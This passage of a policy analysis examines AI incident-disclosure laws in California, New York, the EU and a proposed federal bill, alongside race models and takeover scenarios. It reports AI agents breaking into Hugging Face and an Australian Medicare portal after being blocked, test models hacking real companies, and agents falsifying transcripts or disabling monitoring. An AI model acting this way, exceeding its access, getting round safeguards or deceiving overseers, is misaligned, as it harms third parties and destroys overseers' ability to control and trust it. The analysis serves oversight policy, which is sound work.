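The office has begun to hire specialists, including one of the 13 people who wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.). Another has gone to Anthropic, and one of their advisers has gone to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small pool of recruits.

SB 53 gives the office no power to demand logs or interview staff. The Attorney General enforces the law, according to the copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley. He can issue subpoenas under other laws, but by his own account they got him little from OpenAI. Nobody can use SB 53 to order a developer to stop using a model because it is dangerous.

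New York's new office will sit in a department that mainly regulates banks and insurers. The department has required financial companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours for years, so it at least has experience with similar reports. Its power to write rules could partly make up for gaps in its investigative authority, because it could require developers to attach logs or explain causes. It can also act against a large developer whose disclosure statement is missing, but it can't stop a developer that has filed properly from running an alarming model.

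The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may include source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that seems dangerous. Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It could first enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. However, a developer that withdrew a model from the European market might still be able to use it internally in California, so these powers offer little protection against corrupted succession.

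The FRONTIER bill would create a new office but, as introduced, provides no money for it. The Secretary of Commerce would choose an Under Secretary to run it, with no Senate confirmation or fixed term. The Under Secretary would receive audits and unredacted documents but could not issue subpoenas.

| Body | Expertise | Power to investigate | Power to order a change | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
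| California Office of Emergency Services | Emergencies and cybersecurity, with some AI hiring | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 | The outgoing and incoming governors both want stronger powers |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Financial regulation and cybersecurity | Can require further reports by rule | Over missing filings, not dangerous models | Unknown before 2027 |
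| EU AI Office | Its own specialists and a scientific panel | Documents and access to models | Can seek safeguards, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Little record, since enforcement began in August 2026 |
| Proposed Commerce office | Still to be hired, without allotted funds | Audits and full documents, but no subpoenas | The Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency | Depends heavily on one appointee |

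Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list "state capacity" separately from transparency because officials who receive more information may still lack the expertise to understand it. A 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, argues that the federal government must start rebuilding its expertise now.

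Expertise is also easy to lose. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body created in 2022 to investigate major hacks, existed under an executive order rather than a statute. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was still examining an intrusion into American telephone networks. An office created by statute would be harder to abolish, though Congress could still leave it understaffed.

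### The emergency power in the FRONTIER bill

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's law. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, so the Secretary could suspend a model for about four and a half months before needing a new finding.

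The developer would get a quick hearing where the government had to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer that ignored an order could owe $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The power covers internal use, so it could stop a model that was helping to design its successor, which a European recall could not do.

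Only the verification organisations that monitor the very largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and they would have 72 hours to do so. The Secretary would have no duty to act on a referral. Developers' incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on. Each developer would also hire the organisation that monitors it, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that this arrangement produces overly favourable findings.

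The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the July attack. But to suspend the model, the Secretary would have had to show that something far worse than the Hugging Face break-in was imminent.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders by several agencies, but if the Secretary were unwilling to act, no other official could restrict the model. President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

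### What officials did after the 2026 incidents

California officials had little power to order changes after the July attack, so they mostly asked questions and planned new laws. Assembly members questioned the state's emergency office and the companies in August, and senators heard from an AI auditor in October. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and California's attorney general sued it in November. The hearings and letters produced useful testimony but did not oblige OpenAI to change anything.

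Newsom said the attack prompted his response. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he told POLITICO in an interview that California Political Review republished as *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). He had signed the two bills on AI auditing the week before. On 18 September he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

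The order asked whether the state should do four things:

- Place independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits.
- Have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file.
- Require a "kill switch" for frontier models and test regularly that it works.
- Widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like those that companies had recently reported.

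Some of this was in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order also required the agency to publish its application rules for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Newsom could therefore speed up the supply of outside expertise on his own, but not enough to help with an incident in the next few months.

### California's November proposals

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went much further than SB 53. Four outside experts and the emergency office advised on it, and Newsom released it on 18 November.

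The proposals would strengthen three of the four parts of a response. Licensed verification organisations would supply expertise. They would turn state safety standards into tests, apply them throughout a model's development and give the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency. Officials would also learn more directly from developers, who would report a wider range of incidents, with the 48-hour deadline for critical ones. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. That figure could provide an early sign of corrupted succession. A reporter still might not see any of this information, but officials would have to guess less about what was happening inside a company.

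The state would also gain power to order changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's press release for the report, lists minimum standards for AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

"Kill switch" can mean a technical requirement that developers of large systems show they can shut their models down, or a legal power for officials to order a shutdown. Officials could use this power if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order when the danger had passed. The emergency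 office would then investigate and update its safety guidance. An order would be of little use if the developer had no way to shut the model down, and neither the order nor the technical ability could recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

"Compelling evidence" is a demanding standard when the possible harm is very large. If suspending a model would cost $2 billion and the catastrophe the model might cause would cost $1 trillion, suspension is worth its cost once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. An official who had to show even a 50% chance would need evidence of a risk 250 times that high. A high standard does help guard against officials who make mistakes or abuse their power, and Fist and colleagues warn against creating regulators that somebody is likely to misuse. Still, lawmakers could set a lower standard for milder orders, such as a two-day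 pause on one training run.

The report could do least to make officials willing to act. *California backs down on AI laws* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that technology companies spent millions of dollars lobbying in California in 2025 and threatened to leave the state. Activists said this persuaded politicians to weaken or drop several protections. SB 53 was among the bills weakened after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An official who shuts down a major company's model will face a much more concentrated form of this pressure, and if the shutdown works, no catastrophe will occur to show that it was needed.

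The legislation hasn't passed. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He thought his successor would probably finish the job, but that it would take five or six months longer (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

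By 2 December even a special session looked unlikely. The old Legislature's term had ended on 30 November, and all its pending bills had lapsed. The legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new Legislature planned to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Micheli expects legislators to give some weight to the new governor's wishes, so the bill has a reasonable chance in 2027.

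A federal law faces a higher barrier. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and kill switches could win majorities that large, but he expects a strong standalone AI bill to be very difficult to pass.

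### Customers, insurers, investors, staff and rivals

People outside government can sometimes act sooner. A hospital can cancel its contract with an AI company tomorrow, while California's emergency office has no comparable power over the same model. But the hospital will see only the public documents, so it will know what the company tested before release, not what has gone wrong since. Customers also have no influence over a model that the company uses only internally.

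Governments also buy AI. In March 2026, Newsom ordered his administration to make sure the AI it buys respects civil rights and privacy. A similar order could require sellers to show the state their incident logs, and the FRONTIER bill as introduced would let states set such conditions on their own purchases.

Insurers have a reason to study incidents, and they can respond simply by raising premiums. Suppose an insurer covers an AI company for up to $200 million in damage to outsiders and expects one such loss in 50 years. The cover costs the insurer about $4 million a year. If the company's records suggest one loss in ten years, that cost rises to $20 million a year, and the prospect of a higher premium gives the company a strong incentive to fix the problem. The state's anonymised yearly summary wouldn't show the insurer which company was risky, so the insurer would have to demand the records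 as a condition of cover. Because it never pays more than $200 million, the insurer also has no financial reason to distinguish a $200 million accident from one that ends civilisation.

Investors can replace a company's directors or refuse it more money. But they profit if the company moves quickly and bear only part of the harm if it causes a disaster, so they may respond to bad news by asking for better security but not slower development.

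Employees understand the reports better than almost anyone and can refuse to keep working. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues soon agreed publicly. CalMatters lists this among the events that alarmed the public before Newsom's order. The researcher did not need a disclosure law to speak out, but a law could have given outsiders more facts to judge the warning by.

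Rival developers responded to OpenAI's disclosure faster than any government did. Within three weeks Anthropic had searched its own test logs and was answering legislators' questions about what it found. It had the experts, owned the records and needed nobody's permission to change its tests. But a rival can fix only its own systems. After the attack, OpenAI also called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

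### Disclosure without the power to stop a model

Critics of the present laws argue that a report is of little use to an office that can't act on it. For example, suppose SB 53 had clearly covered the July attack. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company had disclosed the link publicly. The emergency office would have received a short statement and could have done very little about it. Rob Reich, one of the experts who advised on the November report, says that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

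Supporters of disclosure can reply that the 2026 revelations created the demand for stronger powers. Newsom vetoed a kill switch in 2024 but was asking for one in 2026. In his order, he cites reports of AI agents hacking other companies and of people trying to make biological weapons with AI, and says these revelations led many Americans, and some company leaders, to invite stricter regulation.

The reply is right about disclosure but gives only modest support to disclosure laws. The companies made most of the important announcements voluntarily, and Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Newsom is widely expected to run for president and may have wanted to act on AI anyway. The FRONTIER bill was largely drafted before the attack. SB 53 probably did help by giving officials something to build on. They could propose a wider definition, a shorter deadline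 and outside checks on existing documents, which is easier than designing a whole system during a scare.

Even when there is demand for new powers, creating them takes time. Newsom's order came 59 days after OpenAI's admission, and the recommendations were due 59 days after that. By 2 December, more than four months after the admission, California still had no new power to stop a model. That pace would be fast enough for a danger that builds over years, but too slow for a system that seizes control in a week.

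For a takeover, the 60% chance that someone acts looks too high under current law. Any response would depend mainly on the developer, since the state offices can't intervene and the AI Office has barely begun to enforce its rules. A guess of 30% seems more reasonable, and it would halve the chance that a warning prevents a takeover, from 3.6% to 1.8%. If California enacted the November proposals and hired people able to use them, 50% might be reasonable, which would raise the chance to about 3%.

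Gradual disempowerment calls for different powers. CalMatters notes that the November report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out job loss. A shutdown order for one dangerous model would not help people losing wages across the economy. Legislatures can already tax AI profits and share the revenue with citizens, but they would have to be willing to do so without an event like the Hugging Face attack to frighten them, and perhaps after the companies paying most of the taxes had become more important to them than voters.

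## Whether disclosure comes before the crisis

A government with expert staff and the power to stop a model can still hear of a danger too late. Four delays separate the first sign of trouble from an effective reply, and they add up:

total delay = detection + reporting + assessment + response

Detection lasts from the first sign until someone at the developer recognises it. Reporting lasts from then until the news reaches an outsider who could act on it. Assessment is the time that outsider needs to work out what the report means, and response is the time they then need to do something effective about it. The sixth premise, that the report comes in time, holds only if these four stages together take less time than there is between the first sign and irreversible harm.

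A reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so it shortens only the delay after that. A developer that takes three months to notice a problem and two days to report it would meet even the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel proposed, but officials would still learn of the problem three months late.

### What can change during a delay

Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months. It grows by about 2% in 72 hours (New York's deadline), 9% in 15 days (California's) and 68% in the three months between summaries of internal use. It grows eightfold in a year, which is how long the public may wait for a state's anonymised summary.

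On these figures, the incident deadline matters less than the schedule for internal-use summaries. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours saves about 8 percentage points of growth, while moving the summaries from quarterly to monthly saves about 49.

The formula is crude, though. Capabilities can jump when a company moves from one AI model to the next, so a capability may stay flat for ten weeks and then rise by half overnight. A little growth can also matter a lot near a threshold. If a model has 95% of the skill it needs to break into a power grid, 9% growth takes it past the threshold but 2% growth does not. The formula also ignores defences, which may improve over the same months, and assumes a constant doubling time of four months, which might change if AI did most AI research.

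The biggest omission is that harm can spread even when a model's capabilities stay the same. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found exposed credentials on 10 July and were reading files on the company's servers the next day, though nobody had improved the models in between.

### How long the delays were in 2026

The incidents of 2026 provide real dates for detection and reporting. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline for the breach of an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The timeline is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

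The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta all involved Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Irregular's explanation that a fictional company in its tests shared a name with a real internet domain, and that some test environments had internet access by mistake.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told authorities | Became public | Days to find | Days from finding to publication |
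|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Yes, but no date given | 21 July | 9 | 1 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 | 43 |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 24 July | — | 30 July | 85–114 for the earliest | 6 |
| Google's test breaches | May | July | — | 18 September | 31–91 | 49–79 |
| Meta's test breach | — | By late July | — | By 26 August | — | — |

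A dash means these accounts give no date, and a range means the company gave a date only by month. Every company, except perhaps Google, took longer to find the incident than to publish it.

The Medicare case shows all four delays. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research public spending on medicines. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal kept blocking the agent, which found a way round and "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI recorded the breach internally about 54 days later and emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, after another 29. The total is 83 days by the Australian calendar, but Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 because it counts from the American date of the breach.

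If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour deadline, the agency would have heard after 57 days instead of 83. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have heard after 69 days. The agency could not have heard before day 54 under any such deadline, because OpenAI did not know until then.

Assessment was slow for ordinary reasons. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 in the morning to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff check it once a day, and it attracts hoaxes. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, 92 days after the breach. California's reporting portal and New York's new office should at least prevent this confusion, since developers will know where to write.

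A fast report may also be wrong. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The correction came 18 days after the email, when the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A good rule would require a short notice within days and a fuller one later, but California does not require the fuller one.

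The Irregular cases are close to a natural experiment in voluntary reporting, because the firm told all the affected companies in late July and left them to decide when to disclose. Google disclosed last (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). Anthropic published six days after finding its three incidents, while Google confirmed its own only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google said it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). A reporting deadline could have removed the seven-week gap between the two companies, which came from a choice about reporting, but both companies' incidents had already gone unnoticed for months.

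OpenAI's new disclosure framework also allows for delay. Tom's Hardware reports that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", so the public may learn about incidents that hurt outsiders later than it learns about minor ones. Announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it helps others find it, which is a decent reason to delay publication but hardly justifies waiting 29 days to tell the victim.

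### How one disclosure speeds up others

One company's disclosure can lead others to detect their own incidents sooner. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its own records two days later, found incidents dating back to April, and told Irregular on 27 July. The Hugging Face incident also prompted OpenAI to search its earlier training runs, which turned up the Medicare breach. A deadline that makes one company disclose sooner may therefore prompt several others to start such searches earlier.

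The usual delay is probably longer than the delays in the table. The table can include only incidents that somebody found, and companies found most of these because of one spectacular attack. If the July agents had stopped at OpenAI's own network, the Medicare breach might still be unnoticed in the logs.

Victims are a less reliable source of warning than the Hugging Face case suggests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company detected the intrusion in the same week that it announced it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it realised that its own agents were responsible. But the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Australia is investigating why its government's systems missed the Medicare agent. A duty to review victims'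 reports is still worthwhile, although many victims will not notice anything to report.

### What earlier deadlines could have done in July

The first signs of the attack on Hugging Face appeared weeks before it happened. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet when they should not have had access. If the law had made that reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report to officials by 29 May, 43 days before the agents read files on Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have given officials 31 days' notice.

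The security alert of 27 June left much less time. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have required one by 12 July, a day after it began. The length of the deadline matters most when the warning comes about that long before the crisis. When the warning comes six weeks before, whether the law covers early signs at all matters far more.

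Officials would have had to interpret these signs better than OpenAI's own staff did, but Hugging Face might have made better use of them. On 13 May, one of OpenAI's agents tried a Hugging Face user's access token that was exposed online, and on 26 May others used six such tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. But a notice in May could have prompted Hugging Face to look for exposed tokens, and the agents in the July attack started with 14 of them.

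### Why disclosure at release comes late

Under the state laws, the public gets most of its information about a model when the company releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), argues that this may be too late, because companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Stix and colleagues worry about corrupted succession, and about a company gathering great power without anyone outside noticing. Both could happen before a release or without one.

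The 2026 incidents support this concern. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack or the one that entered the Medicare portal, so a duty that begins at release would never have applied to either.

Even when a model does go on sale, the report on it is out of date by the time it appears. The reporter who followed one model from January to June read her first document about it three and a half months after employees had started using it. If capabilities double every four months, the company's best internal model could by then be about 83% more capable than the one the document described.

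Tying the duty to a release may also produce worse reports. Companies are usually in a rush to launch, so they will hurry any document they must finish first, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers will lose research time to it. Tying the duty to a release also encourages people to think that a model is harmless until customers have it, and gives a company that dislikes scrutiny a reason not to release its best model.

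Release is the right deadline for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterwards. Release dates are also easy to check, unlike most events inside a laboratory.

Lawmakers could instead require disclosure when internal use begins, but the rush would then come earlier, and companies would resist describing unannounced products. Disclosure would also still have come after the events of May, which happened while OpenAI was training the agents.

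A regular schedule avoids these problems because no launch has to wait for the report. California and New York already require regular internal-use summaries, but only officials see them. A short public version every quarter would help, and companies could be allowed to delay it by a month or two to protect commercial secrets. Regular reports rely on the last model as evidence about the next, which is reasonable while progress is slow and companies leave a margin of safety. If capability doubled every four months, a company reporting quarterly would need precautions good enough for a model 68% more capable than the one in its last report.

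If D is the doubling time and g is the largest growth that officials will accept between reports, the longest safe interval is

interval = D × log₂(1 + g)

For g = 68%, this gives three months when D is four months, about 23 days when D is one month, and five days when D is a week. Nobody can write a thoughtful risk assessment every five days. At that pace, officials would need a continuous feed of a few simple numbers, such as how many agents are running, how much computing power they use for AI research, and whether monitoring is on. The feed would be quick but shallow, and agents that can disable monitoring could perhaps falsify it too.

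### Fast and slow versions of the scenarios

How much time disclosure has to work depends on how fast AI progresses, which people in the field call takeoff speed. The delays of 2026 give a rough standard. In the best case, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack 14 days after the break-in began, on 25 July, without needing a government order. In the Medicare case, 92 days passed before the prime minister's office even heard about it.

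| Scenario | Fast version | What could still help | Slow version | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A hidden system acts within a week | Plans and precursors | Weaker systems try and fail over a year or more | Incident reports |
| Corrupted succession | A new model generation every few weeks | Plans and precursors | A new generation every six months | Internal-use summaries and incident reports |
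| Multipolar failure | Agents crash a market in an afternoon | Plans and precursors | Automated companies displace others over years | Regular reports on dealings between agents |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI takes over most office work in three years | Plans and data on use | The same over decades | Data on use |

If a takeover lasts a week, a report that takes 72 hours to arrive will come after nearly half of it is over. Officials would have to rely on what they already knew. Precursors, such as an agent's failed attempt to get online on 8 May, could have alerted them months earlier. But a system that hides until it is ready may give no precursors. Officials would then have only the disclosed plans, which don't depend on the model making a mistake or on anyone catching it.

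Belfield lists several plans a company could share before training starts, including how it will watch for unexpected abilities during the run, whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold, and which evaluators will test the model and for how many weeks. Anyone with the plan can later compare it with what the company did. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, but the state laws don't require a plan for each run. Planning can also speed up the response if the company decides in advance which signs will stop a run.

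The 30% chance that a warning of a takeover comes in time was invented, but it still seems fair. It would be right if fast and slow takeovers were equally likely and reports arrived in time for 5% of the fast ones and 55% of the slow ones.

For corrupted succession, a 50% chance that disclosure comes before the crisis now looks too high, because research speeds up in this scenario. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a quarterly summary would cover about 13 years of progress at the old pace. If the dangerous capability sped up as much, it would grow 2.4-fold in 72 hours and about 85-fold in 15 days. A guess of 30% seems better. With the lower figure of 50% for whether developers look and report, this cuts the chance that a warning prevents the catastrophe from about 6.5% to 3.9%. The useful disclosure here would come before a company lets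 its current model design the next one. California's proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development is a step towards that.

Fast multipolar failure leaves even less time. In the electricity example, the harm could be over before any of the four companies had opened an incident file. Market operators could prepare only if they knew beforehand which agents would be trading and how each would react to rising prices. A slow Production Web would leave years for that kind of inquiry, if someone were responsible for it.

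Gradual disempowerment leaves plenty of time for reports, and a delay of 15 or even 90 days makes almost no difference. Advance notice could help in the faster version by giving governments longer to set up retraining, one of the preparations Belfield mentions. But the response may slow down as the harm grows, which is a harder problem. A legislature could tax AI profits within two years while voters still earn most of the country's income, but it may need much longer once they don't. The point of no return could therefore come well before the wage figures look alarming, and the 90% chance of acting in time is probably somewhat too high.

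## Ways disclosure could make matters worse

The seventh premise is that disclosure makes no scenario worse. A warning that arrives too late, for example, may do no good but seems unlikely to do harm. The best-known reason to doubt the premise is a mathematical model in which AI developers become more reckless as they learn more about one another.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

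*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

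A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and team A's capability is 1.4 while team B's is 1.1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would add as much to the risk as to their chances of winning. Team A wins and nothing goes wrong.

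If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. Team A then chooses 0.7 and wins, with a 30% chance of disaster.

If both teams know everything, A can see that it leads by only 0.3. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2, and an almost 20% chance of success is better for B than certain defeat. A therefore has to lower its safety until B has nothing to gain by undercutting it. That happens at a safety level of 0.3, which is the lead divided by e, and the chance of disaster is then 70%.

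Knowledge can also make a race safer. If A has 1.8 and B has 0.6, B can't win even by abandoning all precautions. Once A knows this, it can take every precaution and still win.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible capabilities | 0% | 33% | 42% |

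With n teams, the formulas behind the last two averages are:

Own capability only: (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) = 4/12 = 33%

Everyone's capability: 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) = 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 42%

AI companies have a fair idea of what their own models can do, so a law that made them publish what they know would move them from the middle column towards the last one.

### When information makes a race safer

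This result depends on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, that a team at maximum enmity places no value on coming second, and that each team sets its safety level once and cannot make binding promises. With milder enmity and less variation in skill (e and μ both 0.5), the formulas give a 78% chance of disaster when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they know everyone's, so publicity lowers the risk in this case.

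With five teams instead of two, and e and μ back at 1 and 2, the race is far more dangerous, but disclosure hardly affects the risk. The chance of disaster is about 67% with or without it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. Their two competitors are states, and luck plays a part:

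chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive it is. A lead of 0.3 wins 65% of the time when m is 2 and 95% of the time when m is 10. When m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so states that know they are close have less reason to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, the threshold is about m = 6, where a lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time.

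During the Cold War, the United States sped up both when it learned how far the Soviet Union had got and when it didn't know. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind and sped up its own satellite programme. In the missile race of the same years, the US Air Force believed that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40, and it discovered that the Soviets had 4.

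Competition in frontier AI may be fairly decisive, because companies can often predict roughly how much they will gain from more computing power. However, coming second is still valuable, since several companies earn billions of dollars from similar models. The pessimistic result fits better if the prize is control over all later AI, as some people in the industry believe.

Secrecy can also stop rivals from slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each may be willing to hold back while it can see that the other is doing the same. But if companies hide new models until they deploy them, one of them could race in secret and gain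 a lead of

(1 − g) × L

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed and L is how long models stay hidden. If safety research moves at half speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheat gains a head start worth three months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, the companies can sustain a slowdown only if L is short enough. When the danger is low they race anyway, and when it is high enough they can hold back even with long delays.

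Slightly more openness isn't always better, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) call transparency "double-edged" in *Racing to Ruin*, which uses a related model where stopping is permanent. If two companies only partly trust each other to act rationally, faster detection can tempt each to wait until it sees the other stop. Detection has to become faster still before both will stop at once.

### Capabilities and safety practices

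In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is, and the model gives no reason to hide safety practices. Publishing those practices might even help, because the penalties for breaking a published framework make it a weakly binding promise. If the two teams in the example could bind themselves to complete safety before learning who was ahead, each would have a 50% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 29% in the race where both know everything. However, each would later be tempted to break the promise.

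Whether publication spreads good practices depends on what companies publish. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a game where an unsafe move advanced a player one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had chosen it, or when they had fallen behind. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, so the evidence is tentative, and a short game is a poor model of an AI company. Still, it suggests that a company may copy a rival's unsafe practices as readily as its safe ones.

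AI companies already have some carelessness to copy from one another. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. A law that makes companies publish their standards without setting a minimum lets each company see how far the others have weakened theirs. Customers and officials can see this too, which puts pressure on companies to keep their standards high.

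Safety documents can also reveal capabilities. If a company's framework calls for special safeguards once a model can help design a biological weapon, rivals who see those safeguards in use will know the model has that ability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies respond to a competitor's breakthrough by rushing out their own releases, often cutting short planned safety tests.

The present state laws probably do little to cause this, because the public learns about a model's capabilities at release, when rivals can buy access and test the model themselves. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal for early announcements of new capabilities carries more risk. Even if the government withheld the company's name, rivals could probably guess it, because there are so few frontier companies. In the race model, the effect occurs even if a team knows only that somebody is close behind.

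### Details that help attackers or other models

Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the harm that true information can do when it spreads. OpenAI's engineers could learn a great deal from a full account of how the company's agents took over an internal software service, but so could anyone who wanted to attack a similar service.

The usual remedy is to publish the conclusion and send the details to the government. Belfield suggests a company could say publicly whether its security meets its commitments, and tell only its home government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached. State law allows redactions for the same purpose. This works well if officials can protect what they receive, but an office holding every frontier developer's security details becomes an attractive target itself.

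AI models could also learn from the reports. Developers train models on internet text, and agents can search the internet while they work. A detailed explanation of how investigators caught agents falsifying their transcripts could show a later misaligned model which mistakes to avoid. This risk applies mainly to takeover and corrupted succession, where a system has something to hide.

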